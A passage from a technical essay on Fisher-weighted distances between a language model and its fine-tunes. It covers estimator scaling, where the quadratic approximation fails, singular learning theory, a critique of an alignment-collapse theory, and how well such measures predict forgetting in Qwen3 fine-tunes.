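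The estimates differed much more in scale. On Split MNIST, squared batch gradients needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact estimate did. This is consistent with averaging the gradients over the batch before squaring, which shrinks the importances. The printed formula sums the gradients instead, which would enlarge the importances, and for batches of 128 the two versions differ by a factor of $128^2=16{,}384$. Two popular continual learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, square batch gradients, and van de Ven thinks this is probably the most widely used version. One likely reason is that PyTorch, the standard framework, normally returns only the combined gradient of a batch.

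The exact expectation is harder to compute for language models because it requires a separate gradient for every vocabulary token at every position. For any single weight change, the variance formula for $Q$ avoids computing these gradients and doesn't require choosing labels.

### Reusing the optimiser's average

Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, tested whether Adam's running average of squared batch gradients could replace the diagonal Fisher in six settings. It differs from the Fisher in three ways: it uses observed labels, it squares batch averages, and it includes gradients from earlier weights. With Adam's default setting of 0.999, the average reaches back about 1,000 steps. (The paper says 10,000, which would need a setting of 0.9999.)

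This comparison uses the empirical Fisher, so the results don't show how a Fisher computed from sampled labels would perform. The table covers five of the settings, and higher scores are better.

| Use | Empirical Fisher | Adam's average | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher merging of eight language models | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 (plain average) |
| A related merging method, text classifiers | 93.99 | 94.00 | 93.88 (plain average) |
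| Removing 75% of an image classifier's weights | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 (random choice) |
| Choosing which fine-tuned weights to keep | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 (random choice) |
| EWC on Split CIFAR-100 | 75.96 | 75.30 | 61.82 |

Adam's running average of squared gradients performed about as well as the empirical Fisher in most of these settings. It is less clear how much either improves on weighting all parameters equally. Only the merging rows have a clearly unweighted baseline. For the text classifiers, the gap between the Fisher and the plain average is about a tenth of a point, and it disappears if larger datasets count for more (95.91 for the Fisher, 95.92 for the plain average). In pruning, giving every parameter the same Fisher value would mean removing the smallest weights, which is a stronger baseline than removing weights at random.

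Li and colleagues describe the EWC baseline in one place as training without a penalty and in another as training with an equally weighted penalty. If the baseline had no penalty, the 14-point gain would show only that protecting old weights helps.

EWC was also the only setting in which the scale mattered. Li and colleagues multiplied Adam's running average of squared gradients by the number of examples used for the original Fisher estimate, which they call a useful heuristic with no formal justification. Without this scaling, at the penalty strength chosen for the Fisher, accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 dropped to 61.53%, no better than the baseline. Replacing the running average with one squared gradient computed at the end of training gave 75.38%, so including older gradients did little harm.

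The Fisher and Adam's average did not always match closely. In a harder version of permuted MNIST, where the network isn't told which task an image belongs to and must choose among all the classes, the Fisher scored 48.25, Adam's average 29.64 and the baseline 46.73. When Li and colleagues merged the eight language models using each model's most accurate checkpoint instead of its last, the ranking reversed, with the Fisher scoring 59.0 and Adam's average 55.1.

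The main difficulty in using Adam's average of squared gradients to measure forgetting is that, after fine-tuning, it reflects each weight's importance for the new task. Measuring importance for the original model's abilities would require the optimiser's state from the end of pretraining, and Li and colleagues note that developers don't usually share it.

### Variance from texts and from labels

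Even an unbiased estimate varies from sample to sample. Soen and Sun (2024), in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, split this variance in two. Let $F_i(x)$ be the exact diagonal value for parameter $i$ on input $x$, and $V_i(x)$ the variance caused by sampling labels for that input. With $N$ inputs,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat F_i)=\frac1N\,\mathrm{Var}_x\big(F_i(x)\big)+\frac1N\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[V_i(x)\big]$$

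Sampling more labels per input reduces only the second term, the label term, while adding inputs reduces both. In the model with English and French weights, the label term is zero because both answers have the same squared gradient. If 2 per cent of texts are French, an estimate of the French weight's Fisher value from 500 texts still has a standard deviation of 31 per cent of the true value, all of it due to variation in the number of French texts sampled.

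Noise from sampling labels can be just as large. For the input with a probability of 0.8, the estimate from one sampled label has a mean of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.24. Averaging over 500 similar inputs reduces the standard error to about 7 per cent of the mean. At a probability of 0.99 it would be 44 per cent, because nearly all of the Fisher value comes from a label that the model rarely produces. The variance itself shrinks as predictions become certain, as Soen and Sun note, but the Fisher value shrinks faster than the standard deviation, so the relative error grows.

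They measured the label variance in a four-layer digit classifier and found that the squared-gradient estimate was noisiest in the last layer. That layer doesn't require sampling. If it multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix to produce the scores, the exact Fisher value for the weight linking $a_j$ to label $y$ is the average of $p_y(1-p_y)\,a_j^2$. Computing this exact value should be worthwhile for language models, since Meterez and colleagues found that the most important directions lie mostly in the unembedding layer.

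### Comparing published distances

Several of these choices only rescale $Q$, but by a large factor. Suppose three groups study the same pair of models with the same 1,000 texts of 500 tokens each, and gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated with mean zero. The first group averages squared gradients over tokens. The second sums the gradients within each text, squares the sums, and averages over texts, which gives a value 500 times as large as the first group's. The third also sums the gradients within each text, but averages the sums over batches of eight texts before squaring, which gives a value 62.5 times as large as the first group's. All three would rank a set of fine-tunes the same way, and they would get the same $R$ because a common factor in $F$ cancels.

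Changing the reference data can change both the ranking and $R$. Using observed labels can also change them, as can using batch averages when the mean gradients aren't zero. If one paper reports that fine-tuning favours important directions and another reports that it avoids them, the difference may come only from their reference texts, even if the models behave identically.

To make a weighted distance reproducible, a paper would need to give:

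- the reference texts themselves, or their source, number, length and method of selection;
- the source of the labels, the number sampled per position, and which tokens count (*MIXSD* leaves out the prompt);
- whether squaring happens per token, per text or per batch, with the batch size, and where the calculation sums or averages;
- the checkpoint, the parameters included, the approximation of the matrix and the numerical precision.

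Van de Ven makes a similar request of papers on EWC and warns against copying a penalty strength from a paper whose implementation may differ.

Repeating the estimate on a second sample of texts would show how much of a difference between two fine-tunes is noise. One can also catch errors of scale by adding a small random change to the original weights, measuring the KL divergence on the reference texts, and comparing it with $Q/2$ for that change. Interactions between parameters mostly cancel for random changes, so even a diagonal estimate should come close to the measured divergence, and a missing factor of 500 would be obvious.

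## How far from the starting weights the quadratic formula holds

Even with the exact Fisher matrix and suitable reference data, $Q/2$ approximates the KL divergence only for small weight changes. It treats the network's outputs as a linear function of the weights and the KL divergence as a quadratic function of the outputs, and either simplification can fail while the other holds.

### Three failures in small models

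Suppose a network multiplies a positive input $x$ by a weight $w$ and then by a weight $a$, and predicts the result with Gaussian noise of variance 1. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the Fisher matrix is

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}a^2 & aw\\ aw & w^2\end{pmatrix}$$

and the true KL divergence between two settings of the weights is half the squared difference between their products $aw$.

Moving from $(w,a)=(1,1)$, where every entry of $F$ is 1, to $(10,\ 0.1)$ is the rectifier rescaling from earlier, so the function stays the same and the true divergence is zero. But the weight change is $(9,\ -0.9)$, and the formula gives $\tfrac12(9-0.9)^2=32.8$. The weighted distance is invariant only for infinitesimal steps, though it is still a good guide for short ones. Rescaling by 1.1 instead of 10 gives a predicted divergence of 0.00004, compared with 0.02 for raising both weights by 0.1.

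The formula makes the opposite error at $w=a=0$, where it underestimates the divergence. Changing either weight alone leaves the output at zero, so the Fisher matrix is zero and every weight change has $Q=0$. Yet moving to $(1,1)$ changes the output from 0 to $x$, giving a KL divergence of 0.5.

A milder version of this problem affects low-rank adapters. Training usually starts with one of the two factors at zero, so the adapter initially changes nothing. In the small network, this corresponds to $w=1$ and $a=0$, where $a$ has an importance of 1 under $F$ and $w$ has an importance of 0. If training ends at $w=2$ and $a=1$, the formula predicts a divergence of 0.5, but the true value is 2. Computing the distance on the product of the factors, which is the change to the weight matrix, avoids the error.

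The formula can also fail when the outputs are exactly linear in the weights. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.999, and a weight change lowers this to 0.001. The logit falls from 6.91 to −6.91. The Fisher information for the logit at the starting weights is $0.999\times0.001=0.000999$, so the formula estimates a KL divergence of $\tfrac12\times0.000999\times13.81^2=0.095$. The true KL divergence is 6.89, which is 72 times the estimate.

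Even much smaller steps cause noticeable errors. If the logit falls by 1, the probability drops only to 0.9973, but the true divergence is 1.44 times the estimate. If it falls by 5, the probability drops to 0.87 and the true divergence is about 11 times the estimate. For an uncertain model, the formula overestimates the divergence instead. Starting from a probability of 0.5, a change of 10 in the logit gives an estimate of 12.5, while the true divergence is 4.3.

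The Fisher value for a logit is smallest when the model is nearly certain of its answer, and people often want to preserve these answers. A weight change that reverses many of them can therefore have a low weighted distance, which is a problem when measuring forgetting.

### Updating the Fisher matrix along a path

All three errors come from using the Fisher matrix at the starting weights for the whole step. The remedy in principle is the Fisher-Rao distance, which da Silva and colleagues used to interpret merging and which updates the matrix along the way. A path $\theta(s)$ from the old weights to the new ones has the length

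$$\ell=\int_0^1\sqrt{\dot\theta(s)^\top F(\theta(s))\,\dot\theta(s)}\;ds$$

and the distance is the length of the shortest such path. For short steps, $\ell^2/2$ agrees with $Q/2$.

For the network that starts at $(0,0)$, the straight path to $(1,1)$ has length 1, and half its square is 0.5, which is the true KL divergence. The rescaled network shows that the result depends on the path as well as the matrix. On the straight line from $(1,1)$ to $(10,\ 0.1)$, the product $aw$ rises to 3.025 and returns to 1, so the path has length 4.05 and half its square is 8.2. This is closer to the true value of 0 than the quadratic formula's 32.8, but still wrong. The path between the same points along the curve $aw=1$ has length zero, but finding it requires a search.

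Even the exact Fisher-Rao distance doesn't give the KL divergence in general. For the yes-or-no model, the distance is 3.02 and half its square is 4.55, but the true divergence is 6.89. The Fisher-Rao distance between two settings of that model can't exceed $\pi$, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit.

A different average along the path recovers the KL divergence exactly if the logits are linear in the weights:

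$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1(1-s)\;\Delta\theta^\top F(\theta+s\,\Delta\theta)\,\Delta\theta\;ds$$

Holding $F$ fixed turns this into $Q/2$. In the yes-or-no example, the Fisher value rises from 0.001 to 0.25 halfway along and then falls again. Its weighted average is 0.072, which accounts for the factor of 72.

*Right Direction, Wrong Step* (2026) uses the same integral form of Taylor's theorem to study looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. Some of their updates point in a helpful direction but go too far. If $A$ is the rate of improvement at the start of an update and $\phi(\alpha)$ is the total improvement after a fraction $\alpha$ of it, then

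$$\phi(\alpha)=\alpha A+\int_0^\alpha(\alpha-s)\,\phi''(s)\,ds$$

The full update does harm when the integral is negative and larger in magnitude than $A$. If $\phi''$ is at least $-L$ everywhere on the segment, applying any fraction of the update below $2A/L$ is certain to help. Such a guarantee needs a bound on the curvature along the whole segment, which a measurement at the starting point doesn't provide. A guarantee that a weight change does little damage needs the same kind of bound.

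Computing the length of a given path takes only one evaluation of the quadratic form per point, so 20 points take about 20 times as long as computing $Q$ once. Finding the shortest path is much harder, because each point on it is a complete set of weights. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 20 points take up 68 gigabytes at two bytes per value, and the search has to adjust them all together while the Fisher matrix changes with each adjustment. Running both models and comparing their outputs is far less work.

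### Singular models

The rescaled network and the network at zero are both singular models, in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. Every point on the curve $aw=1$ gives the output $x$, and every point on the two axes gives the output zero. Classical statistics mostly assumes regular models, in which each function has its own setting of the weights and the Fisher matrix is invertible everywhere. Sumio Watanabe developed a theory of learning for singular models, which include neural networks.

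A central quantity in that theory is the learning coefficient. Its local version describes how quickly the set of good weights around a point $\theta^*$ shrinks as the standard gets stricter. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss at $\theta^*$, which is assumed to be a local minimum. For small $\epsilon$,

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\kappa}\left(\ln\tfrac1\epsilon\right)^{m-1}$$

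for some constant $c$ and whole number $m$, and the exponent $\kappa$ is the local learning coefficient. In a regular model with $d$ parameters, the good weights fill an ellipsoid whose width in every direction is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\kappa=d/2$. Twice the coefficient is therefore a kind of effective number of parameters.

If a one-parameter loss is $\theta^2$, making $\epsilon$ 10,000 times smaller shrinks the good interval by a factor of 100, so $\kappa=\tfrac12$. If the loss is $\theta^4$, the interval shrinks only by a factor of 10, so $\kappa=\tfrac14$. The Hessian of $\theta^4$ at zero is zero, so it doesn't distinguish this parameter from one that has no effect on the loss, for which $\kappa=0$.

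The two-weight network shows the same thing. At $(1,1)$ the Fisher matrix $F$ has one non-zero eigenvalue, and half that count, $\tfrac12$, equals the local learning coefficient. At $(0,0)$ it has no non-zero eigenvalues. But if zero is the correct output, the loss near that point exceeds its minimum by $\tfrac12a^2w^2$, and the area where this excess is below $\epsilon$ is roughly proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon\,\ln(1/\epsilon)$. The coefficient is still $\tfrac12$, because it depends on fourth-order terms that $F$ omits.

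Edmund Lau and colleagues developed a way to estimate the coefficient for neural networks. They sample weights near $\theta^*$ by adding noise to gradient descent, so that weights with a higher loss turn up less often, and compute

$$\hat\kappa=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L(\theta)]-L(\theta^*)\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of data points and $\beta=1/\ln n$. With ideal sampling, this gives $\tfrac12$ for the quadratic loss and $\tfrac14$ for the quartic one, whatever constant multiplies them.

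The coefficient is a property of one checkpoint and one set of data. It has no direction, so it can't rank two fine-tunes of the same model or replace $Q$ as a distance. It can show that the count of important directions in the Hessian or the Fisher matrix is misleading at a particular checkpoint.

### Linear regression and linear classification

In linear regression, both simplifications behind the quadratic formula are exact, because the outputs are linear in the weights and the KL divergence is quadratic in the outputs. The Fisher matrix is therefore the same everywhere, so $Q/2$ is correct at any distance. A linear classifier's outputs are also linear in the weights, but its KL divergence is not quadratic in the outputs. In *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023) studied how this affects forgetting.

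If a learner trains on one task after another with an EWC-style penalty so weak that it fits each new task completely, it ends at the weights closest to its old ones among all those that fit the new task. For regression, this learner provably forgets nothing if closeness is measured by the distance weighted by the full Fisher matrix of all earlier tasks, and if some single set of weights fits every task.

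Weights that fit every task give the same predictions on the old data as the current weights, so their weighted distance from the current weights is zero. The new-task solution closest in this distance must then also have distance zero, so it leaves every old prediction unchanged. For example, suppose the old task is to predict 1 for the input $(1,0)$, the current weights are $(1,0)$, and the new task is to predict 3 for $(1,1)$. The Fisher-weighted solution is $(1,2)$, which preserves the old prediction. The solution closest in raw norm is $(2,1)$, which changes the old prediction to 2.

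Evron and colleagues note that a similar guarantee holds for linear networks of any depth and for non-linear networks when training barely changes the gradients.

For classification, they give a counterexample with two orthogonal examples in the first task. Suppose these are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both labelled positive, and training requires a score of at least 1 on each. The smallest weights that do this are $(1,1)$. The model is equally confident about both examples, so the full Fisher matrix is a multiple of the identity and the weighted penalty reduces to a plain L2 penalty.

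A second task adds the single positive example $(0.5,\ -1)$. The nearest weights that give it a score of 1 are $(1.6,\ -0.2)$, and these misclassify $(0,1)$ from the first task. The weights $(4,1)$ would classify all three examples correctly, but their squared distance from the old weights is 9, compared with 1.8 for $(1.6,\ -0.2)$.

Choosing by true KL divergence would have given the better solution, $(4,1)$. Evron and colleagues show that as the penalty weakens, the actual weights are these solutions multiplied by a growing number, so the steps between tasks get longer. If the multiplier is 10, moving to $(4,1)$ raises the score of $(1,0)$ from 10 to 40. For a logistic classifier, this makes a nearly certain answer slightly more certain, and the average divergence over the two old examples is 0.0007. Moving to $(1.6,\ -0.2)$ lowers the score of $(0,1)$ from 10 to −2, and the average divergence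 is 1.06. The quadratic formula gives the same divergence whether a score rises or falls by a given amount, which is correct for a very small step but badly wrong here.

The problem is smaller when the model has more parameters than the old data can determine, because the weights can then change in directions that leave all the old scores unchanged. Evron and colleagues point out that this is the usual situation in high dimensions, so the counterexample doesn't imply that Fisher weighting commonly fails in large networks. They leave open whether any weighting scheme can prevent forgetting in general.

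### Drift into sensitive directions

Springer and colleagues propose a theory of alignment collapse in which curvature has a different effect. It can turn an initially harmless fine-tune towards directions that matter for safety, as in the earlier example where damage grew with the fourth power of time. Their general result concerns one "skill", such as refusing harmful requests. They define the skill by a set of ideal responses and measure damage as the fall in the average log-probability the model gives those responses.

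Let $M$ be the space spanned by the $d$ leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix for that skill, and $P$ the projection onto it. Let $g$ be the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss and $A$ that loss's Hessian. The theory needs three conditions:

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** the $d$ leading eigenvalues are at least $\lambda$, and the others sum to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the gradient has almost no component in the sensitive space, so $\|Pg\|\le\varepsilon$.
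- **Curvature coupling:** the bending of the training path points into the sensitive space, so $\|F^{1/2}PAg\|\ge\gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), the weighted movement into the sensitive space after time $t$ then satisfies

$$\big\|F^{1/2}P\,\Delta\theta(t)\big\|\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2-\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\;\varepsilon\,t-C\,t^3$$

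Springer and colleagues square this drift and conclude that damage grows at least as fast as $\gamma^2t^4$. They call the loss of alignment under these conditions structurally inevitable.

The drift bound is correct but informative only within a window of time. With $\gamma=\lambda_{\max}=C=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the right-hand side is positive between about $t=0.02$ and $t=0.48$. Before that, the small initial overlap could cancel the drift, and afterwards the third-order terms could. The theorem therefore can't be used to estimate how much damage a complete fine-tune does. Also, most fine-tuning uses Adam, whose steps don't follow the gradient flow.

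The conclusion about damage has a more serious gap. The proof gets from drift to damage using the quadratic formula, whose error can be as large as a multiple of $\|\Delta\theta\|^3$. The weights move a distance of about $t\|g\|$, so that error may be of order $t^3$, which for small $t$ is larger than the $t^4$ term it is subtracted from.

The rescaled network is an example where the gap matters. Let the ideal output be $x$, so the base model at $(w,a)=(1,1)$ is optimal, and let the fine-tuning loss be $\tfrac12(a^2-w^2)$. Gradient flow then moves the weights along $(e^t,\ e^{-t})$. All three conditions hold. The sensitive direction is $(1,1)$, with eigenvalue 2. The initial gradient $g=(-1,1)$ is orthogonal to it, and $Ag=(1,1)$ is parallel to it, which gives $\gamma=2$. The weights drift by about $t^2$, as predicted, but $aw$ stays equal to 1, so the damage is zero. At $t=2.3$ the weights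 reach about $(10,\ 0.1)$, where the quadratic formula gave 32.8.

The missing piece is the curvature of the network itself. Write $J$ for the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the initial gradient is exactly orthogonal to all directions that affect the outputs, so that $Jg=0$, then the outputs change by

$$\delta f\approx\frac{t^2}{2}\left(J A g+g^\top(\nabla^2_\theta f)\,g\right)$$

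The coupling condition covers only the first term. In the counterexample, the first term is $2x$ and the second is $-2x$, so they cancel. Exact cancellation is probably rare, and without it the damage grows as $t^4$, with a coefficient that depends on both terms. The fourth-power rate is therefore plausibly typical early on, but the three conditions don't guarantee it.

The theory also assumes that the base model is optimal for the skill, meaning that its probabilities match the ideal ones exactly. That removes the first-order term, so no small weight change can improve the skill. Springer and colleagues offer a weaker assumption, under which damage is at least $Q/2$ minus a third-order error for every small step. This still requires a stationary point, because if the skill had a non-zero slope, a small step up that slope would improve it and violate the assumption. Real models are unlikely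 to be at a stationary point. Before fine-tuning, the two models in their experiments averaged 1.24 and 1.11 for harmfulness on a scale whose best value is 1.

Their experiments test only part of the theory. To check for low-rank sensitivity, they computed a Fisher matrix for each weight matrix from 100 safe answers, after a random projection to 4,096 dimensions, and found that its eigenvalues fall steeply. A matrix estimated from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so some of this steepness comes from the sample size. They also computed an overlap score, but it is a form of $Q$ for the finished fine-tune, so it doesn't show how damage grew during training.

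They didn't measure the coupling because they believe it would take too much computation, but it may be easier than they suggest. The vector $Ag$ is approximately the difference between the fine-tuning gradients at $\theta+hg$ and at $\theta$, divided by a small $h$. If the remaining eigenvalues are negligible, the square root of $(Ag)^\top F(Ag)$ is then close to the left-hand side of the coupling condition. Recording the KL divergence on safety prompts every few steps would test the growth rate directly. On a log-log plot, damage that grows as $t^4$ has a slope of 4, and damage from an initial overlap has a slope of 2.

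*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the loss on harmful content keeps much of its shape after fine-tuning. This suggests that safety-relevant curvature may be more stable than the word "collapse" implies, although the weights can still move to a worse place on a stable loss surface.

### Separating slope from curvature

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* (2026) gives empirical evidence that curvature can do damage even when gradients don't conflict. The experiments fine-tune Pythia-70M, a small language model, on a narrow set of texts, then train it on pretraining data again to study how this second phase erases what fine-tuning taught it. For each step $\delta$ of the second phase, the study splits the change in the fine-tuning loss into a first-order term $g^\top\delta$ and a second-order term $\tfrac12\delta^\top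 H\delta$.

The first fine-tuning phase mixed in different amounts of pretraining data. With a higher share of fine-tuning data, the second-order term contributed more to later forgetting, and the fine-tuning loss became sharper along the direction of the reverting updates. A first-order check for conflicting gradients would miss this second-order contribution.

This result supports measuring curvature, but the study recomputes both terms at each step, much like a path-updated distance. So it doesn't show that a single Hessian from the start of training would predict the total damage from thousands of steps.

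*First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) suggests that second-order measurements are less reliable than first-order ones. In trained transformers, the loss along its own gradient was mainly first-order at a step scale of 0.01 for the median run of each model, although for one run of Pythia-160M this held only up to 0.0001. The study also divided the curvature along the task gradient by the curvature along a random direction. This ratio resembles the alignment ratio $R$, with the Hessian in place of the Fisher. It was large but sensitive to its denominator, which is a particular hazard with the Hessian because positive and negative curvatures can nearly cancel in a random direction.

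### Measurements at fine-tuning distances

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) gives an early argument that fine-tuning stays within the range of a local approximation. It analyses prompt-based fine-tuning, which phrases a task as text for the model to complete. The model therefore often does fairly well from the start. In a simple linear network, the output change after one gradient step has a first-order part proportional to the model's initial error and a remainder proportional to the error's square. If the error is 0.1, these factors are 0.1 and 0.01. The argument doesn't help with pretraining, where the error is too large, and it is weaker for teaching a model facts it doesn't know, where the initial errors are also large.

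Even if it holds, it justifies only one of the two simplifications. The yes-or-no model's outputs are perfectly linear in its weights, but its quadratic estimate was still too small by a factor of 72.

The closest direct measurement comes from Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They pretrained language models with 60 million parameters on 12 to 192 billion tokens, fine-tuned them on computer code at a range of learning rates, and measured the loss on pretraining data afterwards. They compared it with the prediction

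$$L(\theta)+\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta$$

using the actual weight change from each run. The prediction was close to the measured loss at small fine-tuning learning rates. At larger ones it was usually too high, and the gap widened as the learning rate grew.

The accuracy also depended on the base model. The prediction was close for models with little pretraining but much less accurate for those with the most. It was more accurate for models trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights where the loss stays low under small perturbations, than for models trained with a standard variant of Adam. Among the Adam-trained models, it was most accurate for those pretrained with a high peak learning rate. Accuracy varied even though all these models had the same architecture and size, so there is no single step length up to which the formula is safe.

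Watts and colleagues treat the prediction as a rough upper bound on the loss, so that lowering it should lower the worst case. This is useful for training methods. For a distance, it matters more that the prediction isn't too high by the same factor in every run. It exaggerates the damage more for runs with a high learning rate than for runs with a low one, and more for heavily pretrained models than for lightly pretrained ones. Comparing $Q$ across such runs would overstate the differences and could rank the runs in the wrong order.

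Part of the error may also come from the missing gradient term, which would make the prediction too high if fine-tuning moved slightly downhill on the pretraining loss. KL divergence has no such term, so the error in $Q/2$ may be a different size.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) fine-tuned three language models, pretrained on 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens, on news articles. It then scaled each model's weight change $\Delta\theta$ by many values of $\alpha$ and calculated the pretraining loss at $\theta+\alpha\Delta\theta$. It did the same with random Gaussian changes. Models with more pretraining had higher curvature, which explained their greater sensitivity when $\alpha$ was small. When $\alpha$ was large, curvature was not enough to explain it for either kind of change.

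These experiments compare a Hessian with a loss. No published work seems to compare $Q/2$ with the true KL divergence for ordinary fine-tunes of a language model. The comparisons by Lu and Ni come closest for language models, but they concern rounding errors and use a diagonal matrix. Dhawan and colleagues tested image classifiers.

The test would not be difficult. Take a range of fine-tunes of one model and a fixed set of reference texts. For each fine-tune, compute the exact $Q$ once, using the variance formula from the discussion of the diagonal. Then run the model at $\theta+\alpha\Delta\theta$ for values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 1, and measure the average KL divergence from the original model at each token. The ratio

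$$\rho(\alpha)=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\alpha)}{\tfrac12\,\alpha^2Q}$$

should approach 1 as $\alpha$ shrinks. If it approaches another value, there is probably a mistake in the code. The value of $\alpha$ at which it leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.25, say, shows how much of the fine-tuning step the formula covers.

The same calculation can separate the two sources of error. It already produces $\dot z$, the derivative of the model's scores along the weight change. Adding $\alpha\dot z$ to the original scores, converting them to probabilities and computing the KL divergence gives the result for a network that is exactly linear in its weights. The difference between this result and $\tfrac12\alpha^2Q$ comes from treating the divergence as quadratic, and the rest of the error comes from the network's nonlinearity. If most of the error came from the quadratic treatment, using the linearised scores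 would correct that part without updating any matrix along a path.

The arithmetic needs 32-bit weights because bf16 rounds away changes smaller than about 0.2 per cent of a weight's value, which could erase much of a scaled-down fine-tune. For comparing fine-tunes, the most important number is the rank correlation between $Q$ and the true divergence at $\alpha=1$, reported separately for runs with similar raw norms. If $Q$ ranks those runs correctly, it can be useful well beyond the range where its absolute values are accurate.

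## Whether weighted distances predict what fine-tuning damages

Fine-tuning can change a model's outputs without damaging the model, so testing whether a weighted distance predicts damage requires benchmark scores from before and after fine-tuning. Few experiments seem to have compared such scores with a Fisher-weighted measure of the weight change, and they differ in their models, data and formulas.

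### Size and direction in Qwen3 models

*MIXSD* has the most direct comparison for language models. It fine-tunes Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three kinds of new knowledge: facts about invented people and places, invented functions on the digits of a number, and SimpleQA, a set of real factual questions. It measures forgetting as the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on five benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

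The fine-tunes also differ in method. Ordinary fine-tuning trains on fixed answers. In on-policy distillation, the model generates its own answers, and a frozen copy of the original model, which is given the correct answer, supplies target probabilities for each token. The paper's own method, a mixed distillation, trains on answers that the original model generates token by token, sometimes with access to the correct answer and sometimes without. A mixing rate of 0.3 means that about 30 per cent of the tokens are generated without the correct answer.

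The table gives the Pearson correlation of forgetting with the squared norm and with the alignment ratio $R$.

| Model | Checkpoints | Squared norm | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 42 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 4B | 45 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

*MIXSD* concludes that the direction of a weight change predicts forgetting much better than its size. The evidence is strong only for the middle model. If the checkpoints were independent, the 95 per cent intervals for that model would be −0.28 to 0.31 for the squared norm and 0.69 to 0.90 for $R$. For the smallest model, the intervals would overlap, at 0.04 to 0.58 for the squared norm and 0.31 to 0.74 for $R$. The true intervals are probably wider, because some checkpoints presumably come from the same training run. The choice of data also favoured $R$, since the Fisher examples came from the five benchmarks used to measure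 forgetting.

### The missing results for the distance itself

*MIXSD* defines the weighted distance $Q$ but prints no correlation between $Q$ and forgetting. Multiplying $R$ by the squared norm recovers $Q$ up to a factor that is the same for every fine-tune of one model. The paper lists the necessary numbers for twelve converged runs of each model. These are the four runs in which the 4B model learned a small set of invented facts:

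| Method | Squared norm | $R$ | $Q$ (rescaled) | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.2 | 0.99 | 27.9 | 39.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 346.5 | 0.81 | 280.7 | 22.0 |
| Mixed distillation, rate 0.3 | 63.5 | 0.70 | 44.5 | 8.4 |
| Mixed distillation, rate 0.5 | 68.5 | 0.65 | 44.5 | 5.1 |

$R$ ranks all four runs correctly by damage. $Q$ is lowest for the run that did the most damage. $Q$ is ten times as high for on-policy distillation, which moved the weights 3.5 times as far but did about half the damage.

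Those four runs are unusually favorable to $R$, however. The next table therefore uses all twelve converged runs of each model to compute correlations with lost accuracy. A rank correlation uses only the order of the runs, so a few extreme values can't dominate it.

| Model | Squared norm, Pearson | $Q$, Pearson | $R$, Pearson | Squared norm, rank | $Q$, rank | $R$, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
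| 1.7B | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| 4B | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 8B | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Twelve runs are too few for precise estimates, and the advantage of $R$ depends on a few of them. In the 8B model, ordinary fine-tuning on SimpleQA had the highest $R$ (2.14) and the largest loss (41.8 points). Without that run, the Pearson correlation for $R$ is −0.02. In the 4B model, the three ordinary fine-tunes have the three highest values of $R$ and the three largest losses. Among the other nine runs, the correlation is −0.16.

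$Q$ beats the squared norm in five of the six comparisons, though mostly by a small margin. The two measures behave similarly because $R$ varies much less than the squared norm, which therefore dominates the product. Within each model, the highest $R$ is 2.1 to 2.6 times the lowest, while the largest squared norm is 27 to 40 times the smallest. The diagonal approximation may partly explain why $R$ varies so little, since it makes importance look more even than it is.

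### Where each measure goes wrong

Pooling runs from different training sets mixes two questions: which task does more damage, and which method does more damage on a given task. Comparing only runs of the same model on the same training set isolates the second. The table counts how often each measure is higher for the run that lost more accuracy. (It leaves out comparisons between the two mixing rates, because their losses were usually close.)

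| Comparison | Pairs | Squared norm | $Q$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning and mixed distillation | 18 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and on-policy distillation | 9 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| On-policy and mixed distillation | 18 | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| Total | 45 | 27 | 30 | 27 |

Ranking methods by $R$ very reliably places ordinary fine-tuning as the most damaging, but works very poorly for comparing the two kinds of distillation. On-policy distillation usually moved the weights much further than mixed distillation did, in directions with lower Fisher weight, and it usually did more damage. The squared norm correctly orders nearly all the pairs that compare the two kinds of distillation, but gets most of the other pairs wrong. Both the size and the direction of the weight change therefore matter, and a measure that ignores either will fail on some comparisons.

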